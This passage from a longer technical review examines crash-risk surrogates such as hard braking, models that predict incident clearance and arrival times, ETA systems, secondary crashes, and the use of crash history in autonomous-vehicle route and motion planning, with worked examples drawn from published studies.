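The New Jersey study, *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, matched about 45,000 crashes to braking on one-mile sections of interstate highway. Both datasets cover July to December 2024, which avoids the mismatch in Google's study. Each additional braking event was associated with about 1% more expected crashes. The study used a lower threshold than Google's, 6 feet per second squared (about 1.8 meters per second squared), so many of its events would not count as hard braking in Google's study.

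The strength of the link depends on the kind of road and crash. In Georgia, the rank correlation was 0.32 for rear-end crashes and 0.24 for angle crashes, in which one vehicle typically hits the side of another. *Driver Behavior Indices from Large-Scale Fleet Telematics Data as Surrogate Safety Measures*, by Alrassy, Smyth and Jang, covers about 4,500 city-owned vehicles in New York. Hard braking was the better indicator of high collision rates on highways, but hard acceleration was better on other urban roads.

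Where drivers brake also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight intersections with traffic lights, where rear-end crashes were strongly associated with hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. A single count for the whole segment combines drivers who brake that early, perhaps because they are reacting to the back of a queue, with drivers who brake near the line, perhaps only because the light has changed.

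### Whether avoiding braking prevents crashes

There is a good case for using surrogates along with crash records. After a city changes the layout of an intersection, crash records may take years to show whether it has become more dangerous, but braking could show a change within weeks. Braking could also improve the estimate for a road with few crashes. Suppose similar roads average four crashes a year, and this one has twice their braking rate. With Virginia's coefficient, the starting estimate would be 4.7 crashes a year instead of 4. The empirical Bayes method could then raise or lower that estimate using the road's own crash record.

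None of these studies shows that sending a car along a road with less braking makes it less likely to crash. Arora and Li aim to find out whether hard braking "causally links" to crashes, but a regression on existing traffic cannot determine that. If two streets are equally safe for a sober driver but one leads away from a row of bars, drunk drivers will brake hard and crash more often on that street. Hard braking and crashes will then be strongly correlated, even though a sober driver would be no safer on the other street.

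Hard braking can also mean that a driver saw the danger in time. At a blind corner, two drivers may collide before either brakes. If a planner moves cars from a street with frequent hard braking and good visibility to one with a blind corner, hard braking could fall while crashes rise.

An experiment could test this directly. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial in which Google Maps steered trips away from about 100 congested road segments in each of ten US cities, alternating between this routing and its normal routing from day to day. Fewer than 2% of trips received a different recommendation, but speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%. The paper reports effects on speed, fuel and emissions, but not on crashes. Google could switch its braking feature on and off in the same way, although it would need far more trips to detect an effect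 on crashes because they are so rare.

Hard braking may also be a less reliable guide for driverless cars, because some of it comes from people looking at their phones or being dazzled by the sun. A driverless car may have no trouble in those places and may struggle in others where people rarely brake. A short, busy merge is probably difficult for both, and an inattentive human can still run into the back of a driverless car. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* cites research indicating that automated driving may change how vehicles brake at traffic lights. As more driverless cars join the traffic, a road's braking rate could fall without the road becoming any safer for the people still driving there.

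## Blocked roads: predicting clearance and arrival times

The Florida system predicted both how long responders would take to clear a blocked road and when a car would arrive. Clearance time is much harder to predict than arrival time. Li and Shang (2014), in *Incident Duration Modeling Using Flexible Parametric Hazard-Based Models*, studied 2,851 incidents that occurred in 2008 on Beijing's Third Ring Road, an urban expressway.

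### Four phases of an incident

Li and Shang divide an incident into detection, preparation, travel and clearance. Detection ends when someone reports the incident. Preparation ends when operators dispatch a team, travel when the team arrives, and clearance when the site is clear. The Beijing records start with the report, so they leave out detection:

| Phase | Mean (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
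|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 3.5 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Travel | 6.3 | 7.4 | 245 |
| Clearance | 23.4 | 33.5 | 339 |
| Total | 33.2 | 34.8 | 371 |

Clearance time makes up about 70% of the average total and most of the variation. Its standard deviation is larger than its mean because a few incidents took hours to clear.

Delays continue after a crash site is cleared, so *Multi-Task Seq2Seq Framework for Highway Incident Duration Prediction* (2026) measures an incident's duration until traffic flows normally again. Suppose a road can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, 3,000 an hour arrive, and a crash blocks it completely for 30 minutes. When it reopens, 1,500 vehicles are waiting. The queue then shrinks by 1,000 vehicles an hour, so it lasts another 90 minutes. A car that joins the queue as the road reopens waits about 22 minutes.

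### Hazard-based duration models

Li and Shang used hazard-based models, which medical researchers also use to study survival times. The hazard is the rate at which incidents end at time *t*, among those that have lasted that long:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here S(t) is the probability that an incident lasts at least until *t*, and f(t) is the probability density of its ending at *t*. If the hazard were constant, the expected time left would be the same however long the incident had already lasted. If the hazard falls over time, the expected time left increases as the incident goes on.

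In Beijing, an incident that has already lasted 30 minutes is less likely to clear in the next 30 than a new one. Of the 950 incidents Li and Shang set aside for testing, 214 (23%) took more than 30 minutes to clear, and 74 of those (35%) took more than an hour. This is probably because responders clear the easy cases early, leaving the overturned vehicles and serious crashes.

To include the circumstances of each incident, the model for clearance time multiplies a baseline duration T₀ by a factor for each condition:

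T = T₀ × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each *x* describes the incident, and its β shows how much that feature stretches or shortens the duration. Statisticians call this an accelerated failure time model. An overturned vehicle has a coefficient of 0.967, and exp(0.967) is 2.63, so clearance takes 2.63 times as long as for a common crash. These are all the factors with a statistically significant effect on clearance:

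| Condition | Change in clearance time |
|---|---|
| Overturned vehicle | +163% |
| Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. | +74% |
| Each kilometer farther from the city center | +29% |
| Congested road | +19% |
| Each extra minute of preparation | −1.7% |

Because the factors multiply, a clearance that would otherwise take 10 minutes takes 26 with an overturned vehicle and 46 if the crash also happens at night. Li and Shang explain that overturned vehicles need a tow truck, and that crashes at night tend to be more severe and harder to clear in poor light. They have no explanation for the effect of preparation time. The effect of distance is also odd, since a ring road stays roughly the same distance from the center. It may reflect something about particular stretches of the road.

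The model's predictions of clearance time were off by 17 minutes on average. They were within 15 minutes of the true time for 73% of incidents and within an hour for 95%. The errors were small for short incidents but averaged 172 minutes for the 24 incidents that took more than two hours to clear. The model predicted a total time of 36 minutes for one incident that lasted 341 minutes.

### A car 20 minutes away

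A route planner can still make good use of clearance times that it cannot predict individually, as long as it knows how they vary. The following example assumes that they are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The lognormal distribution had the best score for clearance in Li and Shang's table of models, although they name the log-logistic instead in their text.

A lognormal curve has two parameters, which follow from the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s*:

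σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

For Beijing, σ is 1.06 and μ is 2.60. The median is exp(μ), or about 13 minutes, a little over half the mean. The curve matches the 950 test incidents well:

| Clearance time (minutes) | Test incidents (%) | Lognormal curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| 15–30 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| 30–45 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| 45–60 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 60–120 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
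| Over 120 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The curve also gives a benchmark for the hazard model. Predicting 13 minutes for every incident would give an average error of about 17 minutes and be within 15 minutes of the actual time for about 76% of incidents. The hazard model did no better, so the time of day, the type of crash and the model's other inputs hardly improved predictions for individual incidents.

Now suppose responders have just reached a crash that blocks the whole road, and a car is 20 minutes away. There is a 35% chance that the road will still be closed when it arrives. The expected wait for a car that arrives after *a* minutes is

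E(wait) = m × Φ(σ − z) − a × (1 − Φ(z))

where z = (ln(a) − μ)/σ and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For 20 minutes this comes to 23.4 × 0.751 − 20 × 0.352, or about 10.5 minutes. It leaves out the queue.

| Minutes until the car arrives | Chance that the road is still closed | Expected wait (minutes) | Chance of waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 15 | 5.9% |
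| 20 | 35% | 10.5 | 4.5% |
| 40 | 15% | 6 | 2.8% |

If a detour adds 12 minutes, staying on the route is slightly better on average, but the outcomes vary widely. The car has a 65% chance of not waiting at all, a 20% chance of waiting longer than the detour would have taken, and a 4.5% chance of waiting over an hour. A passenger with a plane to catch might sensibly take the detour, while an empty taxi could stay on the route.

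A planner that used only the mean or median clearance time would underestimate the average wait. For a car 20 minutes away, it would predict a wait of 3.4 minutes from the mean of 23.4 minutes, or no wait from the median. The average wait is much longer, at 10.5 minutes, because a late reopening can delay the car for hours, while an early one can't reduce the wait below zero. The planner would therefore reject an 8-minute detour that a planner using the whole distribution would take.

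A planner can also use the distribution to update its forecast while the road is closed. At the start, the expected clearance time is 23.4 minutes. If the road is still closed after 30 minutes, the expected *remaining* time is about 35 minutes. Counting down from the first estimate would give a reopening time that had already passed.

Postponing the decision is often best. Suppose the exit for the 12-minute detour is 10 minutes ahead. There is a 39% chance that the road will have reopened by the time the car reaches the exit, in which case the car can drive on. If the road is still blocked, the expected wait will have risen to about 17 minutes, so the car should take the detour. This plan adds an average of 7.3 minutes to the trip, less than committing to either route at the start, and the car never has to wait at the crash.

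The starting point for measuring time matters as much as the shape of the curve. In Beijing, responders arrived an average of about 10 minutes after the report. If the crash has just been reported, a lognormal curve for the *total* time gives a 56% chance that the road will still be closed in 20 minutes and an expected wait of about 17 minutes. The 12-minute detour would then be the better choice on average. A planner that counted the 23.4 minutes from the report would get this wrong.

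These figures count every incident as a complete closure, but many of the 2,851 probably left some lanes open. A planner would also need to know how many lanes each crash blocked.

### Forecasts from the first reports

In the first minutes, a traffic center knows little about a crash. Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* that police and transport agencies usually need to confirm its severity and duration, which can take days. A model that relies on confirmed severity may therefore predict well on old records but poorly during a live crash, when that input is missing. In *Forecasting Road Incident Duration Using Machine Learning Framework*, Ajit, Mouli and colleagues (2025) use only the information available at the first report, because that is when traffic centers decide whether to send tow trucks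 or open alternative routes.

In *Predicting freeway incident duration using machine learning*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models on incidents from a freeway around Hangzhou, China, measuring duration from the crash to final clearance. The most useful input was the time responders took to arrive, which is part of the predicted duration and is known only once they are there. Ju and colleagues therefore recommend their model for updating a forecast after responders arrive, not for making one at the first alarm.

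Their preferred model had a typical average error of 8.1 minutes, compared with 8.9 for ordinary linear regression. Both figures exclude incidents that lasted more than an hour, which made up 9% of those with complete records. In an earlier run that included them, the average error across the 32 models was 19.4 minutes, about twice the average without them. Even among incidents of an hour or less, the preferred model tended to underestimate how long the longer ones would last.

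Studies often leave out long incidents. *Incident duration prediction through integration of uncertainty and risk factor evaluation* (Salehi, Babaei and Khedmati, 2025) removed extreme durations from its San Francisco data before training. This makes the errors look smaller, but a planner can't apply the same filter because there is no way to tell in advance which incidents will be long. Long incidents also matter most to the planner's decision. In the Beijing example, clearances of more than an hour are only 8% of the total but account for about 65% of the expected wait for a car 20 minutes away.

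Language models can use the written reports that earlier methods mostly ignored. *Multi-Task Seq2Seq Framework* trained one on 4,128 highway incidents in Yunnan, China. The model's input is the incident type and the first alert, which might mention a tunnel or an overturned truck. It predicts each step of the response, such as the arrival of a tow truck, and when that step will happen. Its predictions of the time from detection to normal traffic were off by an average of 14.7 minutes. The data included only incidents lasting 10 to 120 minutes, about three quarters of the original records. A general-purpose language model fine-tuned on the same reports predicted durations much less accurately.

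The predicted steps could give a route planner more information than a total duration, if they are correct. For one rear-end collision, the Yunnan model predicted that responders would close the overtaking lane, but they closed the driving lane. The model also makes its whole forecast from the first alert and doesn't update it as responders send more information.

Jagadeesh, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used language models to predict how badly a crash would slow traffic, which route planning requires when some lanes stay open. A small model extracted the time, the number of vehicles and the number of blocked lanes from the California Highway Patrol's log, using entries up to the end of the five-minute interval in which the first report came in. A larger model combined these details with traffic speeds to predict whether the slowdown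 15 or 30 minutes later would be mild, moderate or severe.

The best language model matched a random forest at 15 minutes and came within a hundredth of its score at 30, although it was given only 24 examples and the forest was trained on 2,221. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. At 15 minutes, GPT-4.1 identified 8 of the 11 severe slowdowns in one run. But only 21 of the 96 incidents it labeled moderate were moderate, so a route planner that relied on these labels would often avoid roads with little delay.

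The drop in speed during the first few minutes was among the strongest predictors, while the number of vehicles and blocked lanes helped somewhat. A fleet with cars near the crash could measure that drop directly, possibly before anyone calls the police.

None of these road studies gives the planner a full distribution of clearance times for each incident. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) aims to produce calibrated distributions from early reports, but for public transport. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) makes no forecast. It assumes that an incident's duration is unknown and has the traffic-signal controller plan as though the blockage will continue. That is reasonable over a short planning period, but in the Beijing example, a route planner that did the same for a car 20 minutes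 away would be wrong 65% of the time.

### How current ETA systems work

The simplest way to calculate an ETA is to estimate the travel time for each road segment and add them up. Errors then accumulate along the route, and the method can miss effects that span several segments, such as a queue spreading back from a junction.

By 2021, Google Maps had switched to a graph neural network to predict arrival times. The model represents the roads as a network and lets information about one road influence the estimates for its neighbors. It combines current and past speeds. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, report that the new model reduced bad ETAs by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney, compared with the previous system.

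A more recent model, from the South Korean company Naver, relies mainly on each road's usual speeds at different times. Kim, Na and colleagues (2026), in *PAtt*, trained and tested it on 294 million trips averaging 35 minutes. Its average error was 8.8% of the trip time, or about three minutes on a typical trip. A simpler rule that combined current and usual speeds had an error of 12.1%.

Neither average measures how well the models perform when a crash disrupts traffic. Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *DSETA* that irregular congestion, including from crashes and holidays, caused about 60% of major ETA failures at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi in 2024. To reduce these failures, their system retrains part of its model every hour on the latest trips. Each night, it discards the hourly changes and updates the model on several weeks of data, so that one day's crash doesn't permanently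 alter what the model has learned about a road.

DiDi tested the model on live requests in three cities for two weeks in 2025, randomly assigning each request to the new model or the old one. In Beijing, the average error fell from 150 to 140 seconds. The share of trips whose predicted time was off by more than five minutes and more than 20% of the actual time fell from 7.3% to 6.3%. The average error fell by 2.4% in Xi'an and 0.7% in Wuhan.

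Hourly retraining is too slow for most individual crashes, since half of the Beijing clearances took less than about 13 minutes. In an offline test, turning off hourly retraining raised the average error by only about two seconds. An ETA model depends on live speeds to react to a particular crash, but they show only the current delay, not when the road will reopen. A separate clearance forecast could estimate the reopening time.

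### Costs that change with the time of arrival

An ETA model also has to work out when the car will reach each segment along the way. Kim and colleagues define the time at which a car enters segment *i* as

tᵢ = t₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dᵢ₋₁

where t₀ is the departure time and each *d* is the time spent on an earlier segment. The time needed for segment *i* then depends on tᵢ, because traffic changes while the car is on its way.

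A safety planner can use the same entry times to look up crash risk. If pᵢ(t) is the risk on segment *i* at time *t*, the risk of the whole route is approximately

p₁(t₁) + p₂(t₂) + … + pₙ(tₙ)

In Minneapolis, the average predicted risk on the fastest routes was about 1.7 times as high at 8 a.m. as at 6 p.m., so using the wrong hour can change the estimate considerably.

Ordinary ETA errors do little harm. If the risk forecast changes once an hour, a three-minute error means using the wrong hour's forecast for only about one segment in 20. The effect on the wait at a blocked road is also small. Arriving a minute later shortens the expected wait by one minute multiplied by the chance that the road is still closed, so if that chance is 35%, a three-minute error changes the expected wait by about one minute. Large errors are more serious, and they are most likely when a crash has already disrupted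 traffic.

Time-dependent risk also complicates the search for a route. Suppose a car can reach junction B at 7:50 with an accumulated risk of 3 per million, or at 8:05 with a risk of 2. The next road has a risk of 1 before 8:00 and 4 afterward, so the total is 4 for the earlier arrival and 6 for the later one. Dijkstra's algorithm, minimizing risk, would keep only the later arrival because it has the lower risk at B, and would discard the safer route. The planner has to keep both arrivals, as it does when there is a time limit.

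The planner can include a closed road in the same calculation by adding the wait expected when the car arrives to the segment's normal driving time. It recalculates both whenever it receives an update that the road is still closed. For a passenger with a deadline, it should also account for the chance of a very long wait, which the average alone doesn't show.

### Secondary crashes

A blocked road can also cause secondary crashes, when drivers reach the end of the queue at full speed or change lanes suddenly to get past. Han and colleagues cite a US government estimate that secondary crashes cause about 18% of freeway crash deaths.

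They looked for secondary crashes among 21,236 crashes on three Florida freeways between 2019 and 2022. A crash counted as secondary if it happened within two hours of an earlier one and up to two miles behind it, where traffic was slower than normal for that place and time. They found 513, or 2.4% of the total. For such crashes to cause 18% of deaths, they would have to be more than seven times as deadly as the average crash, so the government estimate probably uses a broader definition.

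Secondary crashes were more likely where speeds were low and fluctuating. Han and colleagues trained three models to recognize these conditions without using the severity or duration of the first crash. One predicts whether a crash will lead to another. The other two use traffic data from the road behind the first crash, and compare conditions before secondary crashes with those after ordinary crashes and those in crash-free traffic. The first model alone was weak, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.65. Together, the three reached 0.95 and identified 91% of secondary crashes, with a reported false alarm rate of 20%.

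Those results come from test data in which secondary crashes were far more common than on the road. Among 1,000 ordinary crashes, about 24 would lead to another. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the system would catch about 22 of those 24 and raise about 195 false alarms. That many false alarms could be acceptable if the warning only makes cars slow down earlier, but the warning would be a poor reason to send every car on a long detour.

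Whether a detour is safer depends on the roads it uses. The Florida figures give 0.024 secondary crashes per crash. If 2,000 vehicles pass through the affected stretch, each has about a 12 in a million risk of a secondary crash. That is nearly four times the normal risk of driving two miles on an interstate, using the Ohio average of 1.6 crashes per million vehicle miles. But Ohio's arterial roads average about 5 crashes per million vehicle miles, so a four-mile detour on them has a risk of about 20 in a million. The car would be less likely to crash if it stayed on the freeway, unless the detour were shorter than about 2.4 miles.

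The number of vehicles in this example is invented, and the comparison ignores crash severity. If a crash at the back of a freeway queue is much deadlier than one on a city street, the detour could still be safer. A planner should include the risk of a secondary crash when evaluating the blocked road and compare it with the risk of the detour, instead of assuming that any road away from the crash is safer.

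## Using crash history in the vehicle's motion planning

Once the route is fixed, the car's software plans a trajectory, which it replaces several times a second. The software could use crash records here too, for example to slow the car before a bend where others have skidded. Researchers have proposed this, but the proposals described here do not include tests in a vehicle.

### Generating and scoring motion trajectories

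Many planners generate a large number of candidate trajectories, discard the unsafe ones and follow the one with the best score. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that chooses a car's speed along a lane five times a second. The planner samples 128 possible next moves, keeps the best-scoring safe move in each of 32 speed ranges, and extends those in the same way until the plan covers five seconds.

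The cost adds up the following quantity over the whole plan:

jerk² + (speed − target speed)²

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. If the target speed is 15 meters per second, driving steadily at 14 adds a penalty of 1 per second, and driving at 12 adds 9. The penalty does not include collision risk, because the planner discards any candidate trajectory that fails the safety checks.

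Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, put collision risk into the cost itself:

Q = T + β(max Int(t)) + Σ ψ(Cᵢ)

T is the time the maneuver takes. Each vehicle is surrounded by an elliptical safety zone that grows longer with speed. If two vehicles' zones overlap at time *t*, Int(t) is the area of the overlap. Otherwise, it is minus the gap between the zones. β converts the highest value of Int(t) during the maneuver into a penalty, and ψ adds another penalty when forward or sideways jerk exceeds 0.9 meters per second cubed.

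With one of the example settings plotted in the paper, the penalty is 1 when zones just touch, about 0.3 when they are one meter apart, and 148 when they overlap by one square meter. Since T is in seconds, the planner would choose a two-minute wait over that overlap.

Naidja and colleagues tried this with a real car at an intersection without traffic lights in Versailles, France. A human driver was approaching from the opposite side, and the predicted safety zones overlapped. The planner stopped the car for about 3.65 seconds and let the other driver through, although no explicit rule required it to yield. The planner also generated a left turn with consistently lower jerk than 11 turns by one human driver. Its behavior was smooth and sensible, but one encounter is almost no evidence about crash rates.

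The framework uses no crash history, so it would give the same maneuver the same penalty at an intersection with forty past crashes as at one with none.

### Slippery black spots in Hungary

*Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* (Szénási, 2021) proposes giving self-driving cars data on past crashes. A car's sensors may detect a slippery surface only once the car has begun to slide, whereas the car could learn of the hazard in advance from old crash reports. The proposed method is to find black spots (places where crashes cluster), work out what the crashes there have in common, and prepare the car for that kind of crash.

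Hungarian police recorded 128,767 crashes with injuries from 2011 to 2018. Szénási developed the method on one county, Győr-Moson-Sopron, and checked it on another, Heves. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm grouped crashes within about 100 meters of each other and kept clusters of at least five crashes. It found 165 clusters in Győr-Moson-Sopron for 2011 to 2014.

Each crash then got a score for how much a slippery road might have contributed to it. An oily or slippery surface added 1.0, for example, and snowfall added 0.3. The average score across the county was 0.24. Szénási used Welch's *t*-test, which compares the means of two groups, to flag clusters whose average was significantly higher than the county's.

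The clearest case was a long, straight stretch of road with an average score of 0.75. Seven of its eight crashes happened on a wet surface, and in six the vehicle left the road. The satellite image shows no reason for a car to slow down. But two of the crashes were only four minutes apart, so they may have had the same cause.

The statistical test alone is weak evidence. With a 5% significance level and 165 clusters, about eight would pass by chance even if none had an unusually slippery road. Szénási lists four that passed, but a later table in the paper implies six.

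The crashes of 2015 to 2018 are better evidence because they were not used to choose the spots. Crashes inside the flagged spots had an average score of 0.62, compared with 0.19 for all clusters. In Heves the figures were 0.58 and 0.23. Four of the six spots in the first county were flagged again in the later period. The paper gives this agreement as 40%, but that calculation counts the repeated spots twice, and by the paper's definition it is 67%. The sample is tiny, but this is a fairer check than the one used for the routes in Minneapolis and Ohio.

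The check supports a forecast of the kind of crash, but not of its probability. Suppose two places have equal traffic, and one had four slippery-road crashes out of five, while the other had six out of 20. The method is more likely to flag the first place, although the second had more slippery-road crashes. Szénási also doesn't divide by traffic, so a planner would still need to correct for exposure to get the risk to one car.

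At a flagged spot, the car could slow down or take a safer path through it. Szénási also suggests brighter headlights where head-on crashes are common, and a louder artificial engine sound where drivers often hit pedestrians. The paper leaves these responses to later work and tests none of them.

Slowing down could be worthwhile even where the crash risk is modest. Szénási cites a British model in which each change of 1 km/h in average speed changes crash risk by about 3%. Driving 200 meters at 80 km/h instead of 90 takes one extra second, and by that model it would cut the risk by about 26%. If the risk at 90 km/h were one in a million per pass, the car would avoid one crash for every 1,060 hours of delay, compared with 1,770 hours for the compromise route in Minneapolis. However, the model describes the average speed of all traffic, and a single car that slows on an apparently clear road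 may surprise the driver behind.

### Crash severity, street images and hazard rates

In *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2023) also propose using crash records, but to warn the planner about dangerous scenes. They trained random forests on 80% of 1,614,748 US crash records and tested them on the rest. The model distinguished severe crashes from others with 92% accuracy, though labelling every crash severe would have been 80% accurate. Accuracy was 51% with five levels of severity.

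All the training examples are crashes, so the model cannot learn how likely a crash is. Its inputs also include what the driver did to avoid the collision, information that is not yet available to a car approaching a quiet junction.

*Sensing accident-prone features in urban scenes for proactive driving and accident prevention* (2022) uses crash history to identify visual features of accident-prone places. The study clustered 775,443 New York crash records and collected street images from places with at least 50 crashes and from other places. A model trained on such images could assess a street that has no crash record. But because the clusters are based on crash counts not adjusted for traffic volume, the model may partly learn to recognize busy streets.

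In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model how a driverless car's own failures could turn hazards into crashes. The model has eight states, depending on whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is traveling faster than 15 meters per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They use recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars move from one state to another, and they use no crash records.

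Popov and colleagues then assumed various failure rates and calculated the crash risk over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of nonstop driving. If the car missed one hazard in 1,000 but otherwise drove perfectly, it had about a 0.1% chance of a serious crash. If it detected every hazard but its decision-making failed at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the chance of any crash exceeded 3%. These figures help designers decide which component to improve, but they are not forecasts for any actual car because the failure rates are assumed.

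Popov and colleagues' model gives all intersections the same hazard rates, so a car could not use it to decide to slow down at a particular intersection. Crash history might help set separate rates for each intersection. It would not provide the probability that a driverless car fails to handle a hazard, which they also had to assume.

### Crash history as a prior

A planner could combine crash history with live evidence by multiplying odds, as the naive Bayes classifier in Florida did. The history gives the prior, which is the probability of a crash before the sensors detect anything unusual. The planner then multiplies the prior odds by how many times more likely the sensor readings are if a crash is coming than if it isn't. If the prior is 1 in a million and the evidence multiplies the odds by 10,000, the probability becomes about 1%. At a place with three times the prior, the same evidence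 raises it to about 3%.

| Strength of evidence | Prior of 1 in a million | Prior of 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing unusual) | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 23% |

If the car slows at 2%, the crash history changes its decision only in the third row. With weaker evidence it would drive on in both places, and with stronger evidence it would slow in both.

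A higher prior makes the car react slightly earlier as evidence builds up. If a pedestrian is walking toward the curb and the odds that they will step into the road rise tenfold every half second, tripling the prior makes the car react about 0.24 seconds sooner. At 50 km/h, the car covers 3.3 meters in that time.

Some planners would ignore the prior. Hernández-Aceituno, Acosta and Piñeiro (2015), in *Application of Time Dependent Probabilistic Collision State Checkers in Highly Dynamic Environments*, planned paths for a small robot using only the observed movement of nearby obstacles. To avoid needless detours, they treated all collision probabilities below a set minimum as equal. In one example, a minimum of 1% shortened the path by 22% and raised the collision probability by only 3%. With such a minimum, often 0.1% in their tests, a planner would treat priors of 1 and 3 in a million as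 equal until it received strong evidence.

A cost function can use crash history without a threshold. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) adds a cost of R × speed², where R is the predicted risk from road users who may be hidden from view. R could include crash history as well. Adding this term to Nyberg and colleagues' speed cost makes the best steady speed 15/(1 + R) meters per second. An R of 0.1 lowers the speed from 15 to 13.6, and an R of 0.3 lowers it to 11.5. Someone would still have to decide what value of R to assign to a one-in-a-million crash risk.

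The prior should also match current conditions. On the straight road in Hungary, seven of the eight crashes happened when the road was wet. If it is wet 20% of the time and traffic is the same in all weather, the road is about 28 times as dangerous wet as dry. A car that used the average risk across all weather would be too cautious on dry days and not cautious enough on wet ones. But if the planner starts from the wet-road prior, it must not count the wet surface again as new evidence.

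### Whether history adds to live sensing

Crash history could help a vehicle because some dangers can't be seen until it is too late to avoid them. Szénási gives the example of an unfenced playground near the road. A driver who knows about it slows down before any child appears. A car can do the same only if it has that knowledge from a map or from past crashes. If it waited for its sensors to detect a child, it would have less distance to stop.

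However, crash records have the same weaknesses in motion planning as in route planning, such as small counts and roads that have since changed. Live evidence shows current conditions. Nyberg and colleagues mention three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a truck or an SUV hid another road user from a Waymo car. The vehicle blocking the view will be gone the next day, so a map of past crashes is a poor substitute for detecting the blocked view.

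A planner can also slow down for hidden dangers without using crash history. Nyberg and colleagues' planner uses the shape of the road to predict where the car will be able to see little, so it slows down before the crest of a hill even with nothing in sight. Crash history is therefore most useful where neither the sensors nor the map reveals the danger, as with an unexpectedly slippery surface. None of these studies compared the same planner with and without crash history, so it is still unknown whether the benefit outweighs the false alarms. *Risk-aware Trajectory Prediction by Incorporating Spatio-temporal Traffic Interaction Analysis* (2024) calls location-specific priors "underexplored" even for predicting how other vehicles will move, and its risk maps use near misses, not crashes.

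### Keeping a verified emergency maneuver

A wrong forecast is less dangerous if the car can always stop safely. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff, 2016) describes a planner that computes two trajectories at once. The first is comfortable and based on the most likely behavior of the vehicle ahead. The second is an emergency maneuver that must avoid every position the vehicle ahead could reach within physical limits and traffic rules. The planner looks for a new pair every half second. If it finds none, the car carries out the emergency maneuver it already has.

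In a simulation, a car followed vehicles recorded on a Los Angeles freeway. After 4.5 seconds, the vehicle ahead unexpectedly moved into the car's path. The car crashed without the emergency maneuver but avoided the collision with it. However, the check covered only the next second, and stopping from the car's initial speed would take two seconds even at the hardest braking the simulation allowed.

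In the simulation by Nyberg and colleagues, visibility falls from 50 meters to 15 as the car approaches a crest, which may hide a stationary vehicle. The car can brake at 5 meters per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 meters to stop from 15 meters per second. A planner that considered only visible vehicles could not stop in time. Adding a safety filter prevented the collision, but the car braked hard even when the road was empty. The full planner slowed down early and needed no emergency braking.

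If a crash map wrongly rated the crest as perfectly safe, the cost alone would favor driving at 15 meters per second, but the planner would reject every candidate from which the car could not stop within the distance it can see. With 15 meters of visibility, that limits the speed to about 11 meters per second. If the map wrongly rated the crest as dangerous, the car would lose time but could still stop. The protection holds because the forecast affects only the cost, and the planner rejects any candidate without an emergency maneuver, however low its cost. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same principle to a language model that proposes driving maneuvers, computing fail-safe solutions in parallel with the model's decisions.

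The guarantee depends on Nyberg and colleagues' assumptions that the car detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey traffic rules. The car must also be able to brake at the rate used in planning. If a slippery road at the crest halved that rate, stopping from 11 meters per second would take about 26 meters instead of 14.

Crash history could help with this last assumption. At a known slippery spot, the planner could assume the weaker braking and limit the speed to about 8 meters per second. It should use the history only to lower its estimate of the available braking, so that a place with no recorded crashes still gets the normal safety check.

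Emergency braking has its own risks. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a fail-safe maneuver might cause a collision when other road users break the rules, for example by following too closely. Slowing down early and gently makes emergency braking less likely to be needed, which is another reason to use a reliable warning about a place before the car reaches it.

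## US-Accidents: how far results on recorded and simulated data carry over

A route planner that avoids dangerous roads and a motion planner that slows down on them both need crash records. Many researchers get these records from US-Accidents, a free dataset covering the contiguous United States. Moosavi, Samavatian and colleagues published it with a crash prediction model in *Accident Risk Prediction based on Heterogeneous Sparse Data* (2019).

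### Traffic feeds instead of police reports

The records come from the live traffic feeds of MapQuest and Bing, which broadcast reports of congestion, roadwork and accidents from transportation departments, police, cameras and road sensors. A program checked the feeds every 90 seconds by day and every 150 seconds at night, and collected reports of 2.24 million accidents between February 2016 and March 2019. Moosavi and colleagues then added nearby map features, such as traffic lights and junctions, and the weather at the nearest airport station.

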